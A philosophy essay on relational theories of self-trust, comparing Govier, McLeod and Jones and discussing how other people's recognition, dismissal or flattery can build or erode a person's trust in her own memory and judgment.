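# Relational accounts of self-trust and how manipulation and gaslighting erode it

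## What self-trust is and why some philosophers call it relational

Self-trust is an attitude of relying on one's own competence and motives while accepting that they may fail. Philosophers call trust in one's own perception, memory, reasoning and judgment intellectual self-trust, or sometimes epistemic self-trust. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, ask what justifies people in relying on faculties they cannot check from the outside. Feminist philosophers, beginning with Trudy Govier in the early 1990s, ask why some people trust themselves much less than others do. Their theories are called relational because they explain a person's self-trust by how other people treat her.

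Suppose Ruth remembers her brother agreeing last spring to pay half of their mother's rent. He says the conversation never happened, and nobody wrote anything down. Ruth can keep believing her memory, take his word for it, or leave the question open, and none of these is obviously unreasonable. Much depends on how good each of their memories usually is and whether he is short of money. But what she does may also depend on things that have no bearing on what happened last spring, such as whether her family used to laugh at her for getting things wrong or whether her colleagues double-check everything she reports. Epistemologists have mostly studied the evidence about the two memories, while feminist philosophers have mostly studied social influences like the laughter and double-checking.

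### Trust and reliance

Philosophers usually explain self-trust by starting from trust between people, and in particular from Annette Baier's 1986 distinction between trust and reliance. To rely on something is only to make plans on the supposition that it will happen, so a person can rely on an alarm clock. If the clock breaks, its owner may be disappointed, but the clock has not betrayed her, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out. Someone who trusts another person can be betrayed, or at least let down. *Introduction* (Dormandy 2020), the opening chapter of a volume on trust in epistemology, retells the stock example. Immanuel Kant left his house so punctually that his neighbours could supposedly set their clocks by him. If he had overslept one morning, they would have had the wrong time, but they would have had no grievance against him because he owed them nothing.

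Dormandy explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of expectation. A woman who comes home late may expect *that* her partner will have washed the dishes, because he usually does. She may also expect it *of* him, because it is his turn, even on a night when she predicts he will forget. Most philosophers think that trust involves expecting something of someone. They disagree about whether it also requires predicting that the person will do it, because parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager they suspect will abuse the favour, hoping that the trust will make her more responsible. They disagree less about whether trust involves accepting some risk. Someone who watches another person's every move may still be relying on him, but past a certain point she no longer trusts him.

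In her doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy*, McLeod (1999) grants that trust as people ordinarily understand it holds between two parties, but argues that the word still fits self-trust because enough of its other features remain. A person can be optimistic about her own competence and take a risk on it. When she fails at what she trusted herself to do, she feels guilt or shame, which people do not usually feel when a clock they rely on breaks. Dormandy adds that people hold themselves to expectations and can be grateful to themselves for meeting them. If Ruth gives way to her brother and then finds an old text message that proves her right, she may well be angry with both herself and him.

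Self-trust can be distinguished from self-confidence, self-respect and self-esteem. In McLeod's usage, a self-confident person does not consider that she might fail and is shocked if she does, whereas a self-trusting person knows the risk. Self-respect is recognition of one's own moral worth or a good opinion of one's own character, and a person can have either without depending on herself for anything in particular. Self-esteem is a favourable overall view of oneself, and many people who have it would not rely on their memory for dates. Govier distinguishes these attitudes less sharply. She treats self-respect and self-esteem as components of self-trust, and in Govier (1993), *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem*, she also treats self-trust as necessary for self-respect.

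### Why nobody can prove her own faculties reliable

To show that her memory is reliable, Ruth could compare what she remembers of last year with her diary. But to do that, she has to see what the diary says, keep in mind what she set out to check, and draw the right conclusion from the comparison. If she doubts those abilities too, she can test them only by using others, and eventually she has to use the ones she doubts.

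The best-known version of this problem is René Descartes's. He wanted God's goodness to guarantee whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly, but he relied on clear and distinct perception to establish that God exists and is good. In *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, Elizabeth Fricker (2014; not Miranda Fricker, who is discussed below) calls such arguments epistemically circular. Their conclusion need not appear among the premises, but someone who did not know whether her reasoning worked could never find out this way. Fricker regards this as indisputable for a small core of faculties: the ability to grasp obvious truths and valid inferences, and the short-term memory that holds the steps of a proof in mind. She finds it plausible, though less certain, that the same is true of long-term memory, perception and introspection, as Richard Foley holds.

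Foley concluded from this in 2001 that everyone has to start from trust in herself. He leaves part of his reasoning implicit, and Fricker reconstructs it. Nobody can have a duty to do what she is unable to do. A person cannot have any beliefs without using her faculties, so if she is to have beliefs, she has no duty to refrain from using those faculties and is therefore permitted to use them. Fricker notes that this permission is weak, because it provides no positive evidence that the faculties work. Foley adds a requirement of reflection. If a person examines her beliefs and her ways of forming them as carefully as she can, and they still seem mostly reliable to her, then she is in the best position she can reach and her beliefs are rational. Those beliefs could still be almost entirely false, since a brain in a vat that is fed illusions might pass the same test.

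Two other epistemologists reach a similar conclusion by different arguments, and neither objects to the circularity. Keith Lehrer (1997) thinks that beliefs are reasonable when they support one another. He gives a special role to the belief "I am trustworthy in what I accept", which supports all the others and is supported by them. Linda Zagzebski (2012) holds that a rational person settles conflicts among her beliefs, feelings and wishes in favour of whatever she trusts most, and that her trust in her own faculties is normally stronger than any particular doubt about them.

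The obvious worry is that this licenses stubbornness. Dormandy passes on an objection by Cohen (1999): on Lehrer's view a person who thought herself infallible could come out justified, provided that all her other beliefs fitted in. Foley and Zagzebski reply that self-trust has to go with self-criticism. That makes it a default, which a defeater can overturn. (A defeater is a reason to give up a belief, because it is probably false or because its support is unsound.)

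Ruth faces a potential defeater for her belief, which is her brother's disagreement. Foley and Zagzebski think that anyone who trusts her own faculties must, to be consistent, give some initial credit to other people's, since theirs are much the same. On their view, the brother's denial carries weight from the start. Fricker rejects this argument. She thinks Ruth should drop a firm belief in favour of his when she has positive evidence that he is the better judge of this particular matter, which his flat denial does not provide.

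I find two gaps in this picture hard to ignore—

so a reader of Foley might object, and Dormandy supplies material for both complaints. The first is that the argument from inevitability covers a person's faculties taken together. She would be paralysed if she relied on none of them, but Ruth can perfectly well go without a belief about one conversation last spring. And relying on a faculty falls short of trusting oneself. Zagzebski herself compares trusting her faculties to trusting her car. Dormandy answers that a person also decides when and how to use her faculties, so that she depends on herself to manage them responsibly. She thinks that people do this better when they trust themselves, because people tend to live up to the trust that others place in them. That last step is an analogy from trust between people, and it would need testing.

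The other complaint is that careful reflection cures stubbornness only if the person reflecting can judge her own abilities fairly. Dormandy reports Mari Mikkola's argument that negative stereotypes unconsciously make some people too cautious and self-critical when they reflect. Telling such people to reflect more conscientiously could make matters worse.

### Where other people come in

McLeod's thesis opens with a nurse and counsellor whom she calls Lee. Lee entered an infertility programme confident about how much she was willing to go through. When she spoke up for her needs, staff labelled her a problem. Because she had a history of trauma, she asked before one procedure how many people would be in the operating room, and her physician told her three. She counted eight while her lower body was exposed and her legs were in stirrups. Nobody forced her to stay, but she could not bring herself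 to leave, and she begged the anaesthetist to knock her out.

The circularity argument applies to Lee equally before and after the programme, since she could not prove her faculties reliable at either point. But she became less willing to depend on herself, and McLeod attributes this largely to how the clinic treated her. One patient's account, drawn from letters of complaint, cannot show how often this happens or how much Lee's earlier trauma contributed, but it illustrates the kind of loss the feminist philosophers have in mind.

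The first of their main texts was Govier's 1993 article in *Hypatia*, and she returned to the subject in 1998. McLeod finished her thesis in 1999 and published a book under the same title in 2002. Her publisher says the book describes how physicians' authority and the unequal power of men and women can stop patients from trusting themselves to choose by their own goals. Jones (2012), in *The politics of intellectual self-trust*, applied the idea to perception, memory and reasoning. She argues that people acquire and keep intellectual self-trust through their social relations, and that inequalities of power therefore affect it.

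A relational account is a theory on which self-trust or autonomy depends on a person's relations with others. McLeod calls self-trust relational because dealings with others, and the wider social and political environment, can foster or undermine it. She is explicit that self-trust does not hold between two people, as trust in a friend does.

Much of that dependence is on recognition, which means being treated by others as someone whose judgment and testimony count. Dormandy observes that speakers also trust their hearers. When Ruth tells her sister about the conversation last spring, she counts on her sister to treat her as someone who would know. Her sister can do that by believing her, crediting her as the source, or letting her say what she meant. Dormandy suggests that if people regularly withhold recognition a speaker deserves, she may come to trust herself less and stop offering what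 she knows, and then miss discussions in which she could have corrected and improved it. Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wronging someone in her capacity as a knower. The standard example is disbelieving a woman out of prejudice. Doubting her because she has been wrong about such things before is not an injustice of this kind.

Govier and McLeod value self-trust chiefly because it supports autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains as acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. Alessandra Tanesini defines autonomy in belief as the ability to form and revise one's views responsibly in the light of one's own reasons, which she distinguishes from doing without other people's help. Govier argues that autonomy requires critical reflection, and that reflection is of little use to someone who cannot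 rely on its conclusions. Such a person can weigh every consideration correctly and still leave the decision to somebody else.

Philosophers disagree about how self-trust depends on other people. On a causal account, the way others treat a person produces or destroys her self-trust, but the self-trust itself is a state of that person. On a constitutive account, standing in certain relations with others is part of having self-trust. Marina Oshana's view of autonomy is constitutive in this sense. She holds that an enslaved person lacks autonomy whatever her state of mind, because autonomy includes real power over the direction of one's life. Suppose a drug gave Lee back overnight every attitude and habit she had before the programme, while everyone around her went on treating her as a problem. On the causal account, she has her self-trust back, though she may soon lose it again. On the constitutive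 account, she still lacks something self-trust requires, and no change in her alone could supply it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Govier's position as causal and McLeod's as constitutive. It calls McLeod's constitutive because she makes autonomy depend on *justified* self-trust, and whether self-trust is justified depends partly on how competent the person really is. This reason seems weak, because the accuracy of Ruth's memory is a fact about Ruth and does not appear to involve a relation to anyone else. McLeod does describe self-trust as socially constituted, but she explains the phrase by saying that others can foster or undermine it, which is a causal claim. Cases like Lee's directly support the causal claim, but the constitutive claim needs further argument.

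None of these philosophers thinks that more self-trust is always better. Govier (1993) accepted that a person can have too much, although she considered a core of it indispensable, and McLeod thinks that both excess and deficiency undermine autonomy. Jones (2021), in *From Group Scaffolded Individual Self-Trust to Group Self-Trust*, calls self-trust well calibrated when it roughly tracks competence. Her example of poorly calibrated self-trust is an incel, a man who blames women for his lack of sexual partners. He goes online to find others who endorse his views and teach him to fend off counter-evidence, and the ample recognition he gets further entrenches his views.

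On Jones's account, a better community can improve calibration, because people who know that others will rely on their word take more care over what they assert. Their reliability then tends to rise along with their self-trust. She admits that the two may still not match, since someone who arrives with too much self-trust may acquire even more. Similarly, if Ruth discovers that she doubts her memory because her family used to laugh at it, she still has to find out whether her memory is any good.

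## What trusting oneself consists of, according to Govier, McLeod and Jones

Govier, McLeod and Jones all call self-trust an attitude, by which they mean more than an estimate of one's abilities or a habit of using them. They disagree about its object and about how much belief it contains. Most of the evidence in that dispute comes from cases where a person's opinion of her abilities conflicts with her behaviour. Suppose Ruth concludes from her diaries that her memory for conversations is excellent, and sincerely says so when asked. But whenever her brother contradicts her, she drops the subject and looks for old messages. She trusts her memory if her opinion of it decides the question, but not if her behaviour does.

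### Govier on motives, competence and vulnerability

In *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem*, Govier gives self-trust the same elements as trust in someone else: a positive sense of the person's motives and competence, willingness to depend on her, and acceptance of the vulnerability this brings. Ruth trusts herself about last spring if she thinks she remembers such things well and isn't distorting them in her own favour. She must also be willing to act on her memory, say by telling her mother's landlord to expect half the rent from her brother, and accept that she may have to apologise to both men if she is wrong.

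Ruth's motives matter even though the question is only what somebody said. She saves money if her version is right, and even a person with an excellent memory can convince herself that she remembers what suits her. If Ruth were sure of her competence but suspected her motives, she would lack full self-trust on Govier's account.

*Govier on Trust* (Pinto, 2013) collects Govier's views on trust in general, mainly from two books published in 1997 and 1998. Govier holds that trust rests on beliefs and feelings and involves expectations. It comes in degrees and varies with context. For example, one may trust a man to deliver a parcel but hesitate to let him repair a computer. People often have evidence for their trust, but they expect more than strict induction from that evidence would support. They also tend to interpret what the trusted person says and does favourably. If Ruth interprets her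 own actions in the same way, she will treat getting a dinner date wrong as a slip, whereas someone who distrusted her own memory would take it as further proof that it was failing.

Govier also distinguishes trust by how much thought has gone into it. Small children have innocent trust in the people who teach them, meaning that they could not put a doubt into words. Adults mostly trust implicitly, until something makes them stop and think, such as a clash with what they already believe. If they still accept the claim after thinking it over, their trust is reflective. Govier drew these distinctions for testimony, though Pinto thinks they are useful more widely, and they fit Ruth well. She relied on her memory implicitly until her brother denied the conversation. If she thinks it over and stands by her memory, she trusts it reflectively, and probably with more reservations. So checking is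 compatible with self-trust, although people who have lost their self-trust also check a great deal.

Govier, in a passage quoted in Carr's *Self-trust and self-confidence*, says that one way to have too much self-trust is to be more confident in one's character and abilities than past experience warrants. She thinks an autonomous person needs a core of self-trust. This core is presumably not trust in any one skill, since people with a very bad sense of direction can still run their own lives well. They do need some trust in their ability to judge and decide, though it is difficult to say how much.

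One of her illustrations comes from a small study by Doris Brothers (1982) of survivors of incest and rape, who had more difficulty trusting themselves than trusting other people. McLeod, who discusses the same study, suggests that a survivor may doubt her ability to tell whom to trust, to cope with decisions, and to know what signals her own behaviour sends. The study is too small to show how common such losses are, but they are much broader than a loss of faith in one's memory for dates, and they give some idea of what the core of self-trust might include.

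### McLeod on extending the concept of trust

McLeod thought that Govier and Lehrer had both passed over the question of how anyone can trust herself if trust holds between two parties. She answers that self-trust keeps enough of trust's other features to count as trust. This answer depends on a theory of concepts from Mark Johnson's book *Moral Imagination* (1993). Philosophers have traditionally tried to define a concept by listing conditions that all its instances meet and nothing else does. Johnson thinks that people start from clear cases, which he calls prototypes, and extend the concept to other things that resemble them in important ways. A North American's prototype of a bird may be a robin, and a New Zealander's may be a kiwi.

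The same goes for moral concepts. McLeod suspects that people who watch a lot of American films think of murder as cold-blooded killing. If they then hear of someone who killed under duress, they have to decide whether the case is similar enough to the film murders. To do that, they need some idea of which features of those murders matter, such as that the killer acted voluntarily. McLeod admits that some features may still be indispensable, since there is no murder unless somebody dies.

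She therefore has to find out which features matter in clear cases of trust and how many of them a person's attitude to herself can share. Her clear cases come from relationships between a child and a parent, two close adults, and a client and a professional. In these relationships, the trusting person is optimistic about the other's competence and moral integrity in some domain. Someone has integrity if she consistently does what she thinks she has most moral reason to do, and she can keep it after a lapse if she owns up and makes amends. The trusting person also expects the other to hold sufficiently similar values and, in some cases, to see their relationship in the same way.

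Baier and Jones had named goodwill, rather than integrity, as the motive people hope for in those they trust. McLeod objects with the case of a doctor who is committed to telling his patients the truth but grows fond of one and hides a serious diagnosis to spare him distress. The doctor acts out of goodwill but still betrays the patient's trust. A patient can also trust a surgeon without supposing that the surgeon has any feelings for her. The change from goodwill to integrity matters particularly for self-trust, because goodwill towards oneself is easy to come by. Ruth may remember the conversation in the way that suits her because she wishes herself well, so she needs to be able to count on her commitment to getting it right.

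Self-trust, like trust in others, involves optimism about competence and integrity. It doesn't need a separate expectation of similar values, because anyone who really endorses a value already expects to go on holding it. McLeod doubts, for example, that a young person who expects to vote for the right when he is older really opposes capitalism now. Self-trust also lacks a relationship between two parties, so the question of how the other party sees that relationship doesn't arise. McLeod thinks the concept of trust can still apply, since people already speak of trust outside personal relationships, for instance when they trust a government institution. But a citizen and an institution are still two parties, so this example shows that trust can exist without a second person but doesn't settle whether it can exist without a second party.

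McLeod also uses integrity to separate self-trust from self-reliance. A person who counts on herself to do something out of habit or fear is only relying on herself, whereas she trusts herself when she counts on her own moral commitment. That fits a resolution to look after a dog, but it is harder to see how it applies to remembering a conversation. McLeod answers that anyone who claims to know something commits herself to claiming it responsibly, which involves weighing the evidence carefully, recognising the limits of what it supports, and not deceiving herself or others. When Ruth tells her sister what their brother agreed to, she is therefore trusting her own honesty as well as her memory.

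When she silently recalls where she parked the car, no such commitment seems to be involved, and McLeod would probably have to call that reliance rather than trust. This seems too strict for intellectual self-trust, much of which concerns small private matters. Govier's looser talk of motives avoids the problem. McLeod is aware of a related difficulty about autonomy. Philosophers dispute whether all autonomous action has a moral side, and if some of it does not, optimism about one's integrity can hardly be necessary for it.

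### Why McLeod thinks self-trust is an emotional attitude

McLeod follows Ronald de Sousa and others in thinking that emotions direct attention. Someone who is afraid of a snake notices every sign that it is still there and could hurt her, and tends to overlook signs that it has gone or was harmless, though enough evidence will usually calm her down. If she accepts that the snake was harmless but keeps edging along the wall, McLeod would say that she is still afraid. McLeod adopts Sue Campbell's idea that an emotion can show itself mainly in behaviour, and concludes that an emotional attitude consists partly of patterns of attention and partly of patterns of behaviour.

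Trust affects how we treat evidence. In Judith Baker's example, the police have substantial evidence that my friend has committed a crime, and I assume that some explanation will clear everything up. My trust draws my attention to her character and away from the evidence, or perhaps keeps me from looking at the evidence at all. McLeod argues that self-trust has a similar effect, citing Govier's observation that people who trust themselves do not easily give way to others who question their abilities.

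McLeod argues that such an attitude is not a belief, using her own family physician as an example. He has an excellent reputation, and as far as she can tell he has always looked after her well. She thinks he is probably trustworthy and has no plans to find another doctor. But he makes her slightly uneasy, and she is always guarded around him. It would be odd to say that she trusts him. It would also be odd to say that she secretly believes he is untrustworthy, because people ordinarily cannot believe something when they think there is strong evidence against it.

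Someone can also believe that a person is trustworthy without trusting them. McLeod has heard that Simone is a trustworthy heli-ski instructor, and believes it. But McLeod has never thought of going heli-skiing, so she has never had a reason to trust Simone with anything.

McLeod's corresponding example for self-trust is a student who speaks hesitantly in class and apologises for her written work. The student does well, knows it, and is not thinking about her shortcomings. McLeod nevertheless says that the student distrusts her academic ability, because her behaviour expresses distrust. A sceptical reader could reply that the student might hesitate for other reasons. Perhaps she has noticed that her classmates dislike women who sound sure of themselves, in which case she distrusts them rather than herself. McLeod can answer that hesitation expresses self-distrust only when it comes from doubt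 about oneself. But then an observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the student distrusts herself, and has to find out why she hesitates.

McLeod holds that self-trust is not a belief, so a person can cultivate it before she has evidence that she is trustworthy. She imagines being scattered and bad at keeping commitments to herself, though she means well. She could cultivate self-trust by concentrating on her good points and spending time with people who encourage them, without forgetting how scattered she has been. She would not yet believe that she was reliable, and her record would rule that belief out. Govier could agree that trust goes beyond the evidence, but she says that trust presupposes beliefs, while McLeod holds that it can exist without any belief that the trusted person is trustworthy.

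### Jones on seeing reasons to doubt

Jones reaches a similar view by looking at cases where self-trust goes wrong. One traveller keeps checking that she has her passport, although she knows she packed it. A pigheaded man stays sure of himself whatever anyone tells him. Jones thinks such cases reveal parts of the mind that are hard to notice while everything is working. She defines intellectual self-trust as a person's stance towards her own cognitive methods and mechanisms, with both cognitive and emotional elements. She rejects the views that it consists of dispositions to rely on those methods or of beliefs about which of them work.

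The stance is one of optimism about one's competence in a given domain. Jones explains its effects by what a person counts as a reason to revise a belief, reopen a question, defer to somebody or withhold judgment, rather than by a feeling of optimism. People with too much self-trust hardly ever see such reasons, while people in a crisis of self-trust see them everywhere. Ruth took her brother's flat denial as a reason to doubt her memory, but her sister might take the same denial as a sign that he is short of money. On Jones's account, this difference explains why Ruth stopped asserting what she remembered and her sister would continue.

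The philosopher Nancy Daukas objected that such people might have beliefs they would not admit to. A woman who sincerely says that she is good at mathematics, but loses her nerve at every challenge, may still believe that women are bad at it. In *Response to Nancy Daukas*, Jones (2012) replied by comparing self-distrust with a phobia. In a case from Patricia Greenspan, a woman who once had a traumatic experience with a dog is afraid of all dogs, including Fido, who is old, arthritic and toothless, and whom she judges to be harmless. Jones concedes that this judgment does not settle what she believes, because a judgment is a momentary act of assent, while a belief is a large bundle of dispositions. If she believed that Fido was dangerous, she would tend to say so, warn other people and draw conclusions from it. She avoids Fido but does none of these things, so she has too few of the dispositions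 to count as believing that he is dangerous.

According to Jones, a person's fear of a dog she believes is harmless is not enough evidence that she unconsciously believes it is dangerous. Jones thinks the fear is better understood as a kind of appearance. The dog goes on seeming dangerous, just as a straight stick goes on looking bent in water after one has learned that it is straight. Similarly, to someone who distrusts herself, the situation seems cognitively risky, and the possibility of error stays at the front of her mind. That is enough to make her hesitate, discount her own judgment when others disagree, and brood over her competence. She may also believe that she is incompetent, but her behavior can be explained without that belief.

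The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the woman who is afraid of Fido does not warn other people about him, while someone who distrusts her memory often does warn people about it. She says "I may be wrong" and "don't take my word for it", and she leaves decisions to others. The phobic woman's failure to warn others is Jones's main evidence that she does not believe Fido is dangerous. The woman who distrusts her memory therefore comes much closer to believing that it is unreliable than the phobic woman does to believing that Fido is dangerous. Jones's view allows for this, since she thinks that whether to credit someone with a belief depends on her whole pattern of thought and behaviour. Jones also concedes that she was too quick to dismiss the view that self-trust must include some belief. After her exchange with Daukas, it remains fairly plausible that a person's self-trust may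 not match her beliefs, but it is less clear how often this happens.

People can also believe they are unreliable and still feel confident. Smokers know that smoking is dangerous, but they aren't thinking about the danger when they reach for a cigarette, which is why governments put frightening pictures on the packets. Similarly, Jones says, many people accept the research on implicit bias and still feel sure of their own judgment in each new case. They can override the impression that the situation is safe, but she expects this to be difficult because emotional processing is fast and starts before reflection does.

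This affects what might help. If Ruth's trouble were a false belief about her memory, her excellent diaries should correct it. Jones doubts that people with a severe lack of self-trust can reason their way out by drawing inferences from their prizes, and thinks they need slow practice in responding differently. Her evidence is mostly anecdotes from conversations with feminist philosophers about crises in their careers. She also draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Someone who asks herself whether she is reliable may instead answer how she feels about her reliability, and her reflection will then only confirm the degree of self-trust she started with.

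For Jones, self-trust is well calibrated when a person tends to recognise good reasons for reopening a question and to ignore spurious ones. Healthy self-trust may require more than this. Tanesini declines to describe arrogant people as overconfident, because a man could be smug about his abilities and, by luck, be justified in his confidence. His self-trust would match his competence but still be flawed. Jones's account deals with this case better than a simple comparison of confidence with ability does, since the man would presumably ignore good objections as well as bad ones. But nobody would discover this if he happened never to meet a good objection.

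| | Object of trust | Kind of attitude | When it is justified | Link to autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govier | One's own motives and competence | An attitude resting on beliefs and feelings, with a willingness to depend on oneself | When experience and other evidence support it | A core of self-trust is necessary for autonomy |
| McLeod | One's own competence and moral integrity in a domain | An emotional attitude made up of patterns of attention and behaviour | When reliable processes, some of them social, produce and sustain it | Autonomy requires justified self-trust, and sometimes justified self-distrust |
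| Jones | One's own cognitive methods and mechanisms in a domain | A stance, partly emotional, that shows in what one counts as a reason to doubt | When one recognises good reasons to reconsider and ignores bad ones | Less central; she is more concerned with inquiry and resistance to epistemic injustice |

### Can a person betray herself?

Someone could accept all of this and still object that "trust" is the wrong word. According to this objection, trust can end in betrayal because it exposes one person to another's free choice, and nobody is exposed to herself in this way. If Ruth resolves to stand up to her brother and then changes her mind, she can immediately release herself from the resolution. If the objection is right, what philosophers call self-trust is either reliance on one's faculties or simply self-confidence.

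One way to explain self-trust is to find two parties inside one person, and Carr describes two models that do this. A woman who drives off on holiday, for example, might remember locking the front door but turn back to make sure. One model, which Carr thinks Govier accepts, treats a person as many interests that can disagree, so the part of her that wants certainty doubts the part that handles practical tasks. The other, which Edward Hinchman uses, treats a person as a series of earlier and later selves, so the woman in the car doubts the woman who left the house. Each model has to divide a person enough for trust to make sense, but not so much that she becomes several people. Carr prefers the second model, though he grants that both rest on controversial metaphysics.

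The model of earlier and later selves fits memory fairly well. Ruth today depends on her earlier self having listened properly last spring, and she can no longer change whether she did. If she misheard, she cannot release her earlier self from that either. The objection works best for resolutions about the future, which a person can revise whenever she likes, but much of intellectual self-trust doesn't involve such resolutions.

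McLeod argues, without appealing to two selves, that people can betray themselves in the ordinary sense by deceiving themselves or by being too weak-willed to act on a commitment they still hold. She agrees with the objector that someone who sincerely revises her values does not betray herself. A woman who was taught to put her family before everything may come to think that view false and give some of her time to friends instead. Her family may be hurt, but she has not wronged herself. But McLeod denies that everyone who breaks a resolution has revised her values. If Ruth gives in to her brother because she dreads a quarrel, while still thinking she ought to stand her ground, she has not released herself from her resolution.

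McLeod cites the guilt and shame that follow such failures as evidence, but she acknowledges its limits, since people also feel guilty about breaking standards they have absorbed without endorsing or adopted only afterwards. A smoker who resolves on New Year's Eve to quit may feel guilty over her next cigarette even though she never seriously thought she would manage it, and so hoped to stop without trusting herself to. McLeod also imagines trusting herself to look after her dog and then neglecting him, but her guilt in that case is most naturally guilt towards the dog. To show that people betray *themselves*, she needs cases in which nobody else was counting on them, and fewer of her examples are like that.

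Govier thought that trusting oneself was less risky than trusting others, because people should know themselves better. McLeod doubts this, citing Hilary Kornblith's argument that introspection cannot detect some of the conditions that distort it, such as paranoia and the unwarranted optimism common among people who seem emotionally well adjusted. To find out whether they have such a condition, people must rely partly on what others tell them. So if trust requires a real chance of being wrong about the trusted party, self-trust meets that requirement.

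Carr thinks that philosophers have done too little to rule out the suggestion that self-trust is only self-confidence, and complains that Govier and Hinchman sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. He places self-trust mainly between desire and intention, where a person decides what she will undertake, and self-confidence between intention and action. For example, a teenager has decided to lie to her parents about drugs and has her story ready, but worries that she will not manage it. She has a desire and an intention but lacks confidence that she will carry the intention out. Carr limits this distinction to action and does not apply it to memory or belief.

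Carr's complaint against Govier seems to be about her wording more than her theory. She does explain excessive self-trust as too much confidence, but her definition also includes accepting vulnerability, and a person can be confident without considering that she is vulnerable. Carr's point about scope is more useful. Someone who trusted herself in everything would also trust her self-trust, which is coherent even if it might make her impossible to correct, whereas someone who distrusted herself in everything would have to distrust her self-distrust, and so would have less reason to maintain it. If he is right, people who seem to have lost all trust in themselves still trust their judgment that they cannot be trusted.

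Dormandy answers the other half of the objection, that self-trust is only reliance on one's faculties. She argues that people can merely rely on themselves, and that this looks different from self-trust. A child who does the bare minimum of homework relies on himself to get it done, without caring whether he learns anything. A reluctant witness speaks in court because she has to, without thinking she has anything important to say. A person who trusts herself cares about her own need to know and holds herself to meeting it, and nobody can sensibly make such demands of a memory system.

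This causes some trouble for Jones, who makes methods and mechanisms the object of self-trust. If only persons can let anyone down, her account may describe reliance rather than trust. She has two replies. First, she treats trust in oneself and trust in others as the same kind of mental state, somewhere between belief and desire, because both shape what a person notices and how she interprets it. Second, she ties self-trust to a capacity to examine one's own beliefs and methods and to endorse, reject or improve them. An alarm clock has methods of a sort, but it lacks this capacity. Revising, deferring and withholding judgment are things Ruth does, while her memory only supplies material. So even on Jones's account, Ruth's trust or distrust is largely directed at herself as a person.

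*Self‐Trust, Social Roles, and Autonomy*, a more recent paper in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, takes up the idea that self-trust is a non-prototypical variant of trust between people. It adds that we often trust others as occupants of a social role, and it distinguishes a role-mediated form of self-trust from general and universal forms. Govier had already noticed that people trust doctors and mechanics they hardly know because of their jobs. Role-mediated self-trust helps explain cases that a list of skills does not. Ruth, a bookkeeper, might rely without hesitation on her memory of what clients have told her, but doubt the same memory with her family, where she is the little sister who always gets things wrong.

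## How other people's recognition sustains self-trust

Ruth trusts her memory with clients but doubts it with her family, and one likely reason is what has usually happened when she relied on it. When she reminds a client that he promised his receipts by Friday, he apologises and sends them, but when she reminds her family of something, somebody laughs. At work she has often been proved right, and people have needed her to be. Relational theorists think such experiences create and sustain self-trust.

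### Learning which judgments hold up

A small child has no record of past judgments to go by. She says there is a dog behind the gate, and her father looks and agrees. She says it is nearly dinner time, and he tells her it is only three o'clock. After many such exchanges, she has some idea of what she is good at judging. She could learn part of this alone, since thin ice will break under her even if her father thinks it is safe. But she can hardly find out alone whether she has used a word correctly, whether her aunt was joking, or whether what she feels is jealousy. If other people are almost the only test of such judgments, how they treat her should affect her self-trust most in these areas.

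Annette Baier called people "second persons", meaning that each of us inherits much from those who formed and cared for us. In *The Social Dimension of Autonomy*, Kauppinen writes that a child must learn from this upbringing to see that some things are worth more than others, to question the conventions around her, and to order her own desires.

Kauppinen also draws on an argument that Johann Gottlieb Fichte published in 1796. Fichte thought that a person experiences any object as a limit on her, so she cannot observe her own free activity by looking for it. Once she made it an object, it would no longer seem free. A summons from another person helps her become aware of it. If a mother asks her daughter which path they should take, the question comes from outside but leaves the answer up to the girl, and so makes her aware that she can decide. Critics ask how she could recognise a summons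 unless she were already aware of herself in some way. Kauppinen concedes that Fichte may have explained only how a vague self-awareness becomes a reflective one. Even so, a child whom nobody ever asks will have few chances to discover that she can judge.

### Confirmation and challenge in adult life

Adults still need others to respond to them, particularly to their feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells McLeod's example of Anna, who miscarries at six weeks and is in turmoil afterwards. People tend not to see such an early loss as something to grieve over, and they say things like "it was a blessing in disguise". Anna comes to feel incompetent at putting her emotions into words. McLeod thinks she doubts herself partly because nobody has treated her grief as reasonable, even though nobody has told her she is wrong about any fact.

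People need more from others than agreement. If Ruth's friend agrees with everything she says, she learns nothing about her memory from his agreement. She learns more from a friend who disputes her account of a holiday, looks through the photographs, and then admits that she was right or shows her that she was wrong.

Even praise can do damage. Allen (2008), in *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, imagines a supervisor who gets a menial job done by repeatedly telling an insecure employee that she is the only one in the department who can do it properly. Allen thinks that such flattery takes away her wish to reconsider her picture of herself, and that her ability to do so then weakens from lack of use. He calls this ability "primary self-esteem", although it is closer to self-assessment than to self-esteem in the usual sense. He expects the same result if someone constantly reminds her of her real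 faults and implies that she can do nothing about them. These are armchair predictions, but they fit the rest of this account, because a response can teach a person how far to trust herself only if it would have been different had she judged differently.

### How being relied on can make someone more reliable

So far other people have only told Ruth how reliable her memory already was. They can also make it more reliable, since people tend, as Jones observed, to take more care when others will rely on their word. Philosophers call such people trust-responsive. Philip Pettit's 1995 paper *The Cunning of Trust* explains this by people's wish for one another's good opinion. By trusting someone, I show that I think well of her, and she will lose my good opinion if she lets me down. Victoria McGeer puts more weight on hope. Someone who trusts hopefully shows the person she trusts what that person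 might be capable of, which can encourage that person to become capable of it.

Suppose Ruth's sister has to decide whether to lend their mother money, and asks Ruth what their brother agreed to last spring. Ruth knows her sister will act on the answer, so she looks up the week in her diary, separates what he said from what she took him to mean, and admits that she is unsure about the starting date. This care makes her more likely to be right. If things turn out as she said, her sister will probably ask her again, and Ruth will have better evidence of how reliable her memory is and more practice in using it carefully.

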